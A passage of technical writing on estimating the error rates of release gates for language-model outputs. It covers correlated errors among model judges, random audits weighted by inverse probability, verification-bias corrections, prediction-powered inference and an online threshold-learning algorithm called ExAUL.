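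A persuasive output cannot influence an event that happens without it, but the record of that event can be unreliable. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked whether a model could tell from screenshots which of two web pages had won an A/B test, an experiment that shows each version to some of a site's visitors. When Dooskin recomputed the statistics behind 336 recorded winners, the labels for this task, 148 (44%) came from tests with no significant difference between the pages, and another 36 lacked the figures needed to tell.

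Blinded experts can be independent of a gate and still be wrong. Dooskin took 50 pairs of pages that had been tested against each other, each with a statistically significant winner, and showed them to 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience of such tests. They picked the winner 48.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, pairs of experts averaged 0.53 with each other, but the experts scored −0.03 with the actual outcomes. Dooskin suggests that the experts share folk wisdom about what makes a good page.

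Dooskin works for the company that sells the judging system, though most of the results are unflattering to it. Web experiments are also unusually hard to predict, and a chemist reading a molecular drawing is probably far more reliable than someone predicting those experiments. But agreement among blinded experts is not in itself evidence that they are right, so a team should test the experts on some cases with known answers.

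### A second model as the check

A second language model is the cheapest check on a language model's output and the most likely to repeat its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one collection of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

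Kim and colleagues then used single models as judges, with each judge's own answers serving as the answer key for the other models. The judge marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given the same one, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

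Newer models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each model chose correctly in 91 to 93% of cases, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

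Choosing a judge from another company made little difference to error correlation, which averaged 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. The average was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. A team that wants a judge with less correlated errors may therefore have to accept a less accurate one.

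Adding judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation ρ, Hossain and colleagues estimate that they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Its correlation was 0.206, which makes it worth about 3.5 independent judges. (The formula concerns the statistical uncertainty of the panel's average error rate. It does not predict how often the majority is right.)

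The most worrying result for gates is that different models can make the same confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, which returns probabilities without first reasoning in text, with three fast, low-priced language models on about 5,000 human-labeled judgments. Despite this difference, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts on Jev's most confident errors matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. A gate's wrong releases are also confident errors, since their scores were high enough to pass the threshold. If they behave the same way, a second model will approve most of them.

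Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels. On all seven sets of graded judgments, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch note that this pattern could come from noisy labels or from a shared tendency among the judges to grade more strictly than people do. They also tried referring Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, this gained at most 2.7 percentage points of accuracy over the best single judge.

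### Do model judges prefer their own outputs?

Earlier research reported that language models favour their own outputs when judging answers, which would be a separate reason to distrust a model's check on itself. Roytburg and colleagues suspected that much of this effect came from hard questions. A model that answers a question wrongly may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, in which case it will sometimes choose its own by chance.

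To separate self-preference from uncertainty about the question, one study replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the judge's vote changed. Across 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, and on one dataset Gemma-2-9B favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 percentage points more than other models' inferior answers.

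*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a clue to authorship by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that they and other models had selected from a shared pool. The judges' preference for their own selections disappeared when they did not know who had made them. When a label named the source, they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

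Removing the source's name from an output is therefore an easy precaution, but it does not address shared errors, which on this evidence are the larger problem. A judge can approve a wrong answer because it would have given the same one, even when nothing identifies the answer's source.

### Fitting a threshold to labels of different quality

Guo and colleagues also compared how much threshold fitting helps with labels of different quality. They tested Jev as a detector of ten kinds of misbehaviour on 44 benchmarks, each with labels from its own scoring method. They call a label validated if a fixed rule derives it from a known correct answer and the model's output, or if someone has measured how well the scoring method agrees with people.

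Jev flags a case when its probability reaches a threshold. Guo and colleagues compared the default of 0.5 with a threshold they fitted on half the cases and tested on the other half.

| Labels | Median F1 at 0.5 | Median F1 with fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.822 |
| Unvalidated | 0.678 | 0.853 |
| Validated | 0.721 | 0.694 |

The whole gain from tuning the threshold came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels. On validated labels, the default threshold did as well as the tuned one, and a threshold fitted on ten labelled cases lowered F1 by 0.025.

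The details do not fully support the conclusion that fitting merely taught Jev the quirks of bad labels. Most of the gain came from four benchmarks scored by a fixed rule, where Jev ranked the cases well but gave nearly all of them low probabilities. If the rule is right, a lower threshold is a sensible correction there. On benchmarks scored by a model judge, the median gain was only 0.052 and could have been zero. The validated and unvalidated groups also contain different benchmarks, and the validated group is small, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the tasks. Even so, an improvement measured on unvalidated labels needs to be confirmed on better ones.

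Human labels, where they existed, also changed the assessment of Jev. On a collection of responses to harmful requests, Jev and the benchmark's usual model judge disagreed 116 times. A team that treated the judge's labels as correct would have counted all 116 disagreements as Jev's errors, but the human labels agreed with Jev in 49% of them.

### When the gate's warning changes the outcome

Later events are also weaker labels if people act on the gate's output before the event. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never drops, and the warning looks like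 a false alarm.

Suppose the model warns that 1,000 patients will have low blood pressure, and 600 of them would have had it without the extra treatment. If treatment prevents it in 400 of those 600, only 200 warnings appear correct, and measured precision is 20% instead of 60%. A treatment that prevented 500 cases would lower measured precision to 10%. A team that requires 50% precision would raise the threshold and lose some of the warnings that were protecting patients.

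The distortion can also make the model look better, as in the palliative-care example from Adam and colleagues. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that gives one group of transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, just under the 10% required for a scarce form of life support. None of them receives it, more of them die, and the next model puts their chance at 0%.

In both cases, comparing predictions with outcomes is misleading once people have acted on the predictions, even if the hospital recorded the outcomes accurately. Balcarcel and colleagues describe two comparisons that remain valid under certain conditions.

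A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole wards or hospitals to use the model or not. Comparing patients' outcomes between the two groups shows whether the model helps, even if its warnings seem to be mostly false alarms. If the model also runs in the control group with its warnings hidden from staff, a team can compare its scores there with outcomes that the warnings did not affect. These trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end.

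Prediction under intervention estimates what would happen to a patient under a stated treatment, for instance with and without early fluids. Data from randomised trials are best for this. With ordinary hospital records, the method has to assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. It also requires positivity, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. This fails if doctors treat every patient above the threshold.

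Suppose a release gate withholds a wrong answer, an editor corrects it, and the customer is satisfied with the corrected version. If the log attaches the customer's satisfaction to the gate's decision, withholding the original answer looks like a mistake. To avoid this, the team can keep the original answer and have someone check it.

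## Estimating error rates from random audits

Even a perfect check can label only the outputs that reach the checker. At a release gate, those are mostly outputs that the gate released, along with the few that users complained about or appealed. A random audit can also reach the rest, because the team selects outputs at random and gives each one a known chance of selection, whether or not the gate released it.

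### How an audit breaks the circle

An audit has four steps:

1. When the gate scores an output, the software assigns it an audit probability π. This may depend on the score or on the gate's decision, but it must be above zero for every output.
2. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the output if the number is below π.
3. A checker judges the original output without seeing the gate's verdict. The log stores the judgment together with the score, the decision and π.
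4. The analyst counts each audited output 1/π times.

The labels now come from the checker, and outputs are randomly selected to get one. An output's chance of being audited may still depend on its score, but the log records that chance, so the weights in the last step correct for the differences.

Those weights are the inverse probability weights that could not repair an ordinary gate log, where withheld outputs had no chance of getting a label. Let Aᵢ be 1 if output i gets an audit and 0 otherwise, and let yᵢ be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

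estimated number of correct outputs = sum over all outputs of Aᵢ · yᵢ / πᵢ

Unaudited outputs contribute 0, so nobody needs to know whether they are correct. The estimate is unbiased, which means it is right on average over repeated draws. For any one output, Aᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, so the average of Aᵢ · yᵢ / πᵢ is πᵢ · yᵢ / πᵢ, which is yᵢ. Adding these averages gives the true number of correct outputs. This holds no matter how good the score is.

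The estimate requires positivity, meaning that every output must have an audit probability above zero. The analyst must also have an accurate record of that probability. If checkers skip long answers without recording it, the true audit probability of a long answer is zero, even if the log lists a higher one. Unresolved cases also weaken the estimate. If 100 audits find 77 correct outputs, 13 wrong ones and 10 that the checker cannot judge, the share of correct outputs in the sample could be anywhere from 77% to 87%.

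In practice, it is usually better to divide by the number of audits that took place than by the number expected. Suppose each of the 2,000 outputs in the 85% band has a 5% chance of an audit, and by luck 110 get one instead of 100. If 94 of them are correct, the formula above gives 94 × 20 = 1,880 correct outputs. Taking 94/110 of 2,000 gives 1,709, much closer to the true 1,700. (Where audit probabilities differ, the equivalent is to divide by the sum of the weights. This introduces a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.)

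The same audited outputs can test any threshold. To estimate the points a threshold would earn, the analyst adds the weights of the correct outputs at or above it and subtracts four times the weights of the wrong ones. Because the audit continues below the current threshold, the team still gets labels from a band it closed after an unlucky month, so it can discover the mistake and reopen the band.

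### How many audits the running example needs

Suppose the operator audits 5% of the 6,000 withheld outputs, or about 100 in each band. For n audits and an observed correct rate p, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

If each sample happens to match its band's true rate, the operator sees the following.

| Withheld band | Audits | 95% interval | Worth releasing, at a break-even of 80%? |
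|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 100 | 78 to 92% | unclear |
| 70% | 100 | 61 to 79% | no |
| 50% | 100 | 40 to 60% | no |

The audit rules out releasing the two lower bands but doesn't settle whether to release the 85% band. Releasing that band could lose up to 200 points or gain up to 1,200. The operator needs about 200 audits in the band to estimate its error rate to within five percentage points either way.

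If the true rate is 85%, even 200 audits would rule out 80% only about half the time, because the interval extends five points either way and the observed rate falls below 85% in about half of all samples. For a four-in-five chance of ruling out 80%, the operator needs about 400 audits. At a 5% audit rate, that means pooling four batches of 10,000 outputs, which is reasonable only if the correct rates stay the same from batch to batch.

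The operator could also divide the same 300 audits differently, with 200 in the 85% band and 50 in each of the others. This would give better evidence about the next possible threshold change, but a less precise estimate of how many correct outputs the gate withholds in total. The margin around the true 4,100 would grow from about 300 to about 390.

Released outputs also need audits, unless another check already covers all of them. A 5% audit of the 4,000 released outputs would find about six wrong ones in 200. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for rare events, puts selective risk between about 1.4% and 6.4%, so an operator could not be sure of meeting a 5% ceiling. Rare errors are easy to miss. In the 99% band, a sample of 100 contains no wrong outputs about 37% of the time, and a band with 3% errors would still produce a clean sample about 5% of the time.

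A team that can audit only a few cases will be inclined to pick the most suspicious ones. Insurers typically do this with claims that might be fraudulent, and *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that it can teach them the wrong characteristics of fraud. The paper recommends choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted chance of fraud. Most investigations still go to suspicious claims, but claims that look harmless also have some chance of being investigated.

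### Checking in private or releasing to see what happens

A team can label a withheld output in two ways. In a private check, an expert judges the output and the user never receives it. In a random release, the system releases it despite its low score, and the team waits for the outcome.

For most text answers, a private check by an expert is enough, and it takes only the expert's time. Random release puts users at risk. In the running example, releasing 100 outputs from each withheld band would gain 25 points in the 85% band, lose 50 in the 70% band and lose 150 in the 50% band. The net loss of 175 points is about 5% of the points gained by using the gate on the whole batch. Labels from release may also be worse, since users miss some errors.

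Refused loans and blocked payments, however, have no outcome to check in private, so payment companies and lenders have randomly approved some cases they would normally have turned down.

### Random release in payments

In his 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes how the payment company Stripe did this. Its model gave each card payment a fraud score, and in his example the system blocked payments scoring above 50. A year after deploying the first model, Stripe trained a second one the same way on newer data, and it performed much worse. Manapat attributes the decline to the blocking, which had removed payments that the second model needed to learn from.

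The first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments that the system would have blocked. Manapat explains the arithmetic with invented numbers. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, the threshold for blocking, and the system lets 5,000 of them through. If 4,000 of those are fraudulent, each represents 20 payments, so about 80,000 of the payments scoring above 50 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50 and go through. The model therefore flags about 80,000 of 90,000 fraudulent payments, or 89%.

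Letting through a flat 5% of payments above the threshold wastes money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends letting through many payments just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores. He imagines a risk team that deliberately allows $10,000 of fraud a month and wants to spend it where the model is least certain.

This saves money but makes some weights very large. If the system lets through one in 10,000 payments at a score of 100, each payment it lets through counts as 10,000. Stripe's estimates over a rolling 90 days jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. In the running example, an audit rate of 0.1% in the lowest band would yield about two audited outputs, each counting as 1,000. With exactly two, the estimated share of correct outputs in the band could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

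Manapat also points out that repeated attempts are not independent. A fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row, so the random draw should apply to the whole checkout session. Similarly, a language model user might rephrase the same question until the gate releases an answer.

*Discriminative Data-driven Self-adaptive Fraud Control Decision System with Incomplete Information* (2018) reports a similar experiment on Microsoft's online sales. For one week, in a sample of at most 3% of transactions, Microsoft approved every transaction that its system had rejected in its final decision. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls such a control group a simple form of exploration. More elaborate methods adjust the threshold while collecting labels.

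### What random loans cost a lender

Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compares these loans with 39,579 the company had accepted in the normal way. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell at least three months behind. The share of bad loans was 66% among those approved at random, compared with 39% among those accepted normally.

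Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans to measure how misleading the normal ones were. They estimated a scoring model's AUROC from accepted applicants only and compared it with the AUROC on the random sample. The estimates were typically off by about 0.12, a large error for a model whose true AUROC was about 0.80. Reweighting the accepted applicants did not help (the error was 0.13), as one would expect if some kinds of applicant hardly ever got a loan.

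To value their own methods, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375, interest of 17.33% and a lender that recovers half of what defaulters owe. Under these assumptions, with 66% bad loans, the lender loses about $80 per loan, or about $158,000 on the whole sample. This estimate indicates only the order of magnitude. The assumptions are probably too pessimistic for Monedo, because they imply that its normal loans would also have lost about $21 each.

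A lender can reduce the cost of random approvals by randomising only near its threshold. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a lender that sorted applicants into creditworthy, uncreditworthy and marginal, and approved the marginal ones with a preassigned probability. The lender learns nothing about the applicants it considers uncreditworthy, because it never approves them, but it learns whether to move its threshold a little.

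### Verification bias and the Begg–Greenes correction

Pooling audit labels with the outcomes of released outputs can give misleading estimates. Suppose the operator in the running example has checked all 4,000 released outputs and 5% of the withheld ones. The labelled data then contain 3,880 correct releases and about 205 correct outputs that the gate withheld. A simple count gives a recall of 95%, although the true figure is 48.6%. The same method gives 44% as the share of wrong outputs that the gate withheld, but the true share is 94%.

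Medical researchers call this verification bias. It occurs when patients with a positive test are more likely to get the definitive examination than patients with a negative one. Analyzing only the examined patients will overstate sensitivity (recall) and understate specificity, which for a gate is the share of wrong outputs it withholds.

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate the problem with a hypothetical cancer screening programme in which 500 people have a scan and some of them have a biopsy.

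| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was negative for 35 of the 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%.

The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, extends the biopsy results to everyone with the same scan result. Two thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, so about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have it. One in eight biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, so about 50 of the 400 people with normal scans have it. Sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, and specificity is 350 out of 383, or 91%. The correction reverses the earlier impression that the scan was good at finding cancer and mediocre at ruling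 it out.

The correction is inverse probability weighting. Each biopsy after a normal scan counts as ten, because one in ten people with normal scans had a biopsy, and each biopsy after an abnormal scan counts as 1.33. The probabilities are known in a planned audit, but in the screening example they are estimated from the observed shares, and the correction is valid only if the 40 people with normal scans who had a biopsy resemble the other 360. If doctors chose those 40 because of other symptoms, they probably had cancer more often than the rest.

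*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analyses data from 403 men who each had three screening tests for prostate cancer. Doctors recommended a biopsy if any of the three was positive. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had flagged something on his scan. Taken literally, the Begg–Greenes formula applies his biopsy result to the other 220 men, so it counts either all of them as having cancer or none of them. Day and colleagues note that the usual recommendation is to examine a random share of the people who test negative.

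### When an audit finds few misses

Random selection removes the bias, but the estimate can still be very unstable. Cronin and Vickers show this by changing only the number of cancers found in the 40 biopsies after a normal scan.

| Cancers found after a normal scan | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

Each of these cancers stands for ten, so a single biopsy result can shift the estimated sensitivity by more than ten percentage points. Chance could easily make the count two instead of five. Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published research. One study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

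They also simulated a screening study with 5,000 people, of whom 10% had the disease, and a test with a true AUROC of 0.750. In each of 2,000 runs, they examined only some of the people and applied the correction. They varied how many people they examined and how strongly they favoured those with high test results.

| People examined | Who they were | Range of 95% of the estimates | 95% intervals that contained the truth |
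|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | mostly people with high results | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 60% | mostly people with high results | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
| 10% | spread fairly evenly | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | almost nobody from the lowest three tenths | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

With the correction, the average estimate was close to the truth in the first three designs, but the estimate from a single study could be far off. Covering the whole range of results mattered more than doing many examinations. About 500 examinations spread over that range gave better estimates than about 3,000 that left out the people with the lowest results.

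The intervals failed because Cronin and Vickers computed them by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original data. If the data contain no missed cases, neither will the new samples, and the interval will be too narrow. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) reports that multiple imputation, which fills in each missing result several times from a statistical model, is more robust than correction formulas in small samples. Cronin and Vickers doubt that any correction can make up for finding no missed cases.

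The strict gate in the running example is less exposed to this problem, because more than two thirds of its withheld outputs are correct and an audit of 300 would include about 205 correct ones. The problem would affect a gate whose withheld outputs are nearly all wrong. If such a gate withheld 6,000 outputs, of which 60 were correct, a 5% audit would include three correct outputs on average, and none about one time in twenty.

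### Adding machine judgments to a small audit

An audit of 400 outputs may take more expert time than a team has, while a second model could judge all 2,000 outputs in the band very cheaply. But the model's judgments may be biased, and judging more outputs does not reduce that bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses a small set of reliable labels to measure the model's error and subtract it.

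Suppose people audit 100 outputs from the 85% band and find 84 correct, while the model approves 91 of the same 100. The model is too generous by seven percentage points. If it approves 92% of the 1,900 unaudited outputs, the combined estimate is 92 − 7 = 85%. In general,

estimate = λ · (average judgment on unaudited outputs) + average over audited outputs of (label − λ · judgment)

The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased if the audited outputs are a random sample, because the model's average judgment enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel on average. This holds even for a very bad model. (If audit probabilities differ, the corrections need the weights 1/π.)

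A bad model can still make the estimate less precise. With λ at 1, a model that approved outputs by tossing a coin would roughly triple the variance in the 85% band. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore chooses λ from the data, so that a useless model gets a λ near 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

With the best λ, L audited outputs and U unaudited ones, the variance is

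(variance using human labels only) · (1 − ρ² · U/(L + U))

where ρ is the correlation between the model's judgments and the human labels. If unaudited outputs far outnumber audited ones, the model saves a share of about ρ² of the human labels. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of them.

The number of audits saved depends heavily on whether the checking model repeats the gate's mistakes. If the model wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs and catches 90% of the wrong outputs in the 85% band, about 39 audits are as informative as 200 without it. If it instead misses many of the same errors as the gate and catches only 20% of the wrong outputs, the operator still needs about 177 audits. Shared errors remove most of the benefit but don't bias the result, as they would if the operator used the model's verdicts directly as labels.

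In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on machine translation, using six collections in which people had rated every translation. They treated only 20 to 200 source texts as having human ratings, added automatic scores for another 800, and estimated how much better one translation system was than another. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size.

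The 95% intervals based only on GEMBA, a language model that scores translations, were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined GEMBA with the human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. MetricX narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU, an older scoring method, did.

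Gao and colleagues also found that, with human ratings only, comparing two systems on different texts instead of the same ones raised the variance by an average of 16 to 181%, depending on the collection. Using the same texts therefore reduced the ratings needed for a given precision by about 14 to 64%. A team comparing two thresholds gets this benefit automatically if it applies both to the same audited outputs. Only outputs that score between the two thresholds affect the difference, so auditing other outputs adds nothing to that comparison.

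Very small audits remain risky. Gao and colleagues found that the standard significance test for combined estimates can produce too many false positives when there are few human labels, partly because λ must also be estimated from the data. For such cases they recommend a permutation test, which avoids the usual normal approximation but assumes that the differences are symmetric. The figure of 39 audits above is especially fragile because a sample that small would contain only about six wrong outputs from which to estimate how many the checking model catches.

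## Learning a threshold from partial feedback

An audit produces error rates, but someone still has to use them to set a new threshold. If the mix of questions keeps changing, both steps have to be repeated. Online learning combines them in an algorithm that picks a threshold for each output as it arrives, receives whatever feedback that choice produces, and adjusts before the next output.

What the algorithm can learn depends on which release decisions reveal whether an output was correct. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users reveal this for released outputs, and sending every withheld output to an expert reveals it for withheld ones. In other systems, the algorithm gets no feedback unless someone pays to have an output checked.

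### Regret

Researchers in online learning usually measure an algorithm by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. In the running example, the strict gate earns 3,400 points per batch and the best threshold earns 3,900, so a team that keeps the strict gate adds 500 points of regret with every batch.

A learning algorithm's regret should grow more slowly than the number of rounds T. If regret grows in proportion to √T, a hundred times as many rounds bring only ten times the regret, so the average regret per round falls to a tenth. Low regret means only that the algorithm does about as well as the best threshold, which may be useless if the score is useless.

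### Truth after release: one round of ExAUL

Learning theorists call feedback one-sided if it follows only one of two possible actions. They also call the problem apple tasting, because you find out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, designed an algorithm named ExAUL for language models whose users rate the answers they receive. It chooses among H evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, usually 1,000 of them. Each threshold has a weight, and all weights start out equal. A round has five steps:

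1. The algorithm draws a threshold at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
2. The model answers the question, and the gate releases the answer if its score reaches the drawn threshold.
3. If the gate released the answer, the user marks it as right or wrong.
4. The algorithm finds every threshold that would have made the same decision and computes the loss they all share.
5. It divides that loss by the probability of drawing one of those thresholds (plus a small constant γ), and lowers their weights accordingly. A weight w becomes w · exp(−η · estimated loss), where η sets the speed of learning.

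The loss in step 4 combines two penalties:

loss = (a + λd) / (1 + λ)

The first penalty, a, is 1 for a withheld answer and 0 for a released one. The second, d, is 0 for a correct release, 1 for a wrong release, and α for a withheld answer, where α is the selective risk the operator will tolerate. Lee and colleagues set λ to √T, so over a long run the losses for these three outcomes are close to 0, 1 and α.

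With α at 0.2, this loss is the running example's scoring in different units. Subtracting five times the loss from 1 gives about 1 point for a correct release, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for withholding. The best threshold under this loss releases three bands, with a selective risk of 7%. This risk is far below α because releasing any band that is wrong more than about 20% of the time increases the loss.

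### What one response reveals

Suppose ten thresholds are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer's score passes eight of them. The gate then has an 80% chance of releasing the answer. If it does and the user marks the answer as wrong, all eight thresholds would have led to the same mistake. Ignoring γ, each of the eight gets an estimated loss of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Lee and colleagues call this reuse of one response "feedback unlocking".

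If the algorithm instead draws one of the two stricter thresholds, the gate withholds the answer. Both strict thresholds get an estimated loss of 0.2/0.2 = 1. The other eight get no update, because the loss from withholding is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so the algorithm can't use it to infer the loss from releasing the answer.

The division makes the estimates right on average. The eight lenient thresholds get 1.25 in 80% of draws, which averages to 1, and the two strict ones get 1 in 20% of draws, which averages to 0.2. This is inverse probability weighting again, and it works here because the random draw gives every response some chance of release. The constant γ limits the weights. With 30,000 rounds and 1,000 thresholds, γ is about 0.0076, so no response gets a weight above about 132. It also makes the estimated losses slightly too low.

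So ExAUL explores by occasionally showing users low-scoring answers at random. Otherwise it could not detect that a strict threshold was withholding good answers.

One definition in the paper looks like a decision label. The feedback variable e is 0 for a correct release and 1 for a wrong one, and it is also 1, "wrong", for every withheld answer. But the selective risk is

(sum of e over released answers) / (number of released answers)

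so the value of e for withheld answers never enters it. The penalty d ignores that value too. In the running example, averaging e over everything would give the current gate an error rate of 61.2%, from 120 wrong releases and 6,000 withheld outputs. Its selective risk is still 120 out of 4,000, or 3.0%. A team that exported e as a column of correctness labels would bring the circularity back.

### From regret to selective risk

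Lee and colleagues turn a bound on regret into a bound on the share of wrong releases by comparing ExAUL with the strictest threshold, which withholds everything.

Let R be the number of releases, and let V be the number of wrong releases minus αR, so that V is positive if selective risk exceeds α. Over T rounds, the strictest threshold collects T of the first penalty and αT of the second. ExAUL collects T − R of the first and αT + V of the second. Its total loss is therefore higher by (λV − R)/(1 + λ), and this difference cannot exceed the regret. Rearranging and dividing by R gives

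selective risk − α ≤ 1/λ + (1 + 1/λ) · regret/R

ExAUL's regret is at most on the order of √(T · ln H), so the excess risk shrinks roughly as 1/√T, provided the gate keeps releasing a reasonable share of answers. This holds for any sequence of questions, including one chosen by an opponent who has seen all earlier decisions. Exp3-IX, an ordinary algorithm of this type, updates only the threshold it drew, and its bound has an extra factor of √H, about 32 for 1,000 thresholds.

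Even the better bound needs a lot of data. With 1,000 thresholds, half the answers released and 95% confidence, it allows selective risk to exceed α by up to 14 percentage points after 30,000 rounds and 2.5 points after a million.

### How ExAUL performed

In the experiments, ExAUL did much better than its guarantee. On 30,000 questions that people had typed into Google, with α set to 20%, the shares of wrong answers among those released were:

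| Method | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Exp3-IX | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Same approach with the truth shown every time | 16.6% | 17.2% |

A similar ordering appeared when Lee and colleagues split longer answers into 3,528 single claims and set α to 30%. Without a gate, 47.8% of claims were wrong. ExAUL released 31.8% of the claims, and 25.4% of those were wrong. The version that received the truth about every claim released 26.3%, and 21.1% of those were wrong. More information made the gate stricter, which fits a loss that rejects every group of outputs with an error rate much above α.

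In another test, a second language model picked questions to provoke wrong releases and needless refusals. It began with only hard questions, which made ExAUL withhold more, and then switched to a mixture. Selective risk still ended below the 20% target after 15,000 rounds. In simulated conversations about encyclopedia passages, ExAUL reduced selective risk from 19% without a gate to about 11%, slightly above the 10% target.

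The guarantee applies to the stream as a whole rather than to each kind of question. When Lee and colleagues mixed the search questions with easier trivia and set α to 10%, 16 to 21% of the released answers to search questions were wrong, compared with 5 to 7% for trivia. With GPT-5.4, overall selective risk rose from 7.0% to 13.8% as the harder set's share of the questions rose from one fifth to four fifths. An operator who cares about a particular group of users would have to measure and control that group's risk separately.

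Language models, not people, supplied the feedback in all these tests. GPT-5.4-mini rated the answers in the simulated conversations. GPT-5.4-nano judged the answers to the search and trivia questions against a reference, and it agreed with human judgments in 91.7% of about 4,300 cases. The 8.3% disagreement rate is higher than some of the paper's risk targets, which go down to 5%.

### Prediction sets that hide their own misses

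Some systems release a list of candidates instead of a single answer. A search tool, for example, may show ten documents, one of which answers the question. Conformal prediction sets the length of such lists so that they contain the right item at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Users can point out the right document if it is on the list, but otherwise they can say only that they did not find it. This is called semi-bandit feedback.

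Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, explain how this can start a loop. The tool lists every document whose score is above a threshold. To include the right document 90% of the time, the team needs the score that 90% of right documents exceed. If the team discards the searches that failed, only right documents with high scores remain in its data, so its next threshold is too high and more searches fail. In the simplest case, where each update uses only the successes since the last one, the success rate falls from 90% to 81% to 73%, and is below 50% after seven updates. A gate tuned for 95% recall on decision labels releases fewer items with each update for the same reason.

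The algorithm starts by listing everything and can only raise the threshold. It counts a missed document as if it scored exactly at the current threshold. That is precise enough because the algorithm uses only the number of right documents below the threshold, not how far below they fall. It also adds a safety margin of √(ln T / t) to its estimate of the miss rate after t of T searches. With 10,000 searches and a target of 90%, the tool lists every document for the first 921 searches because the margin takes that long to fall to ten percentage points.

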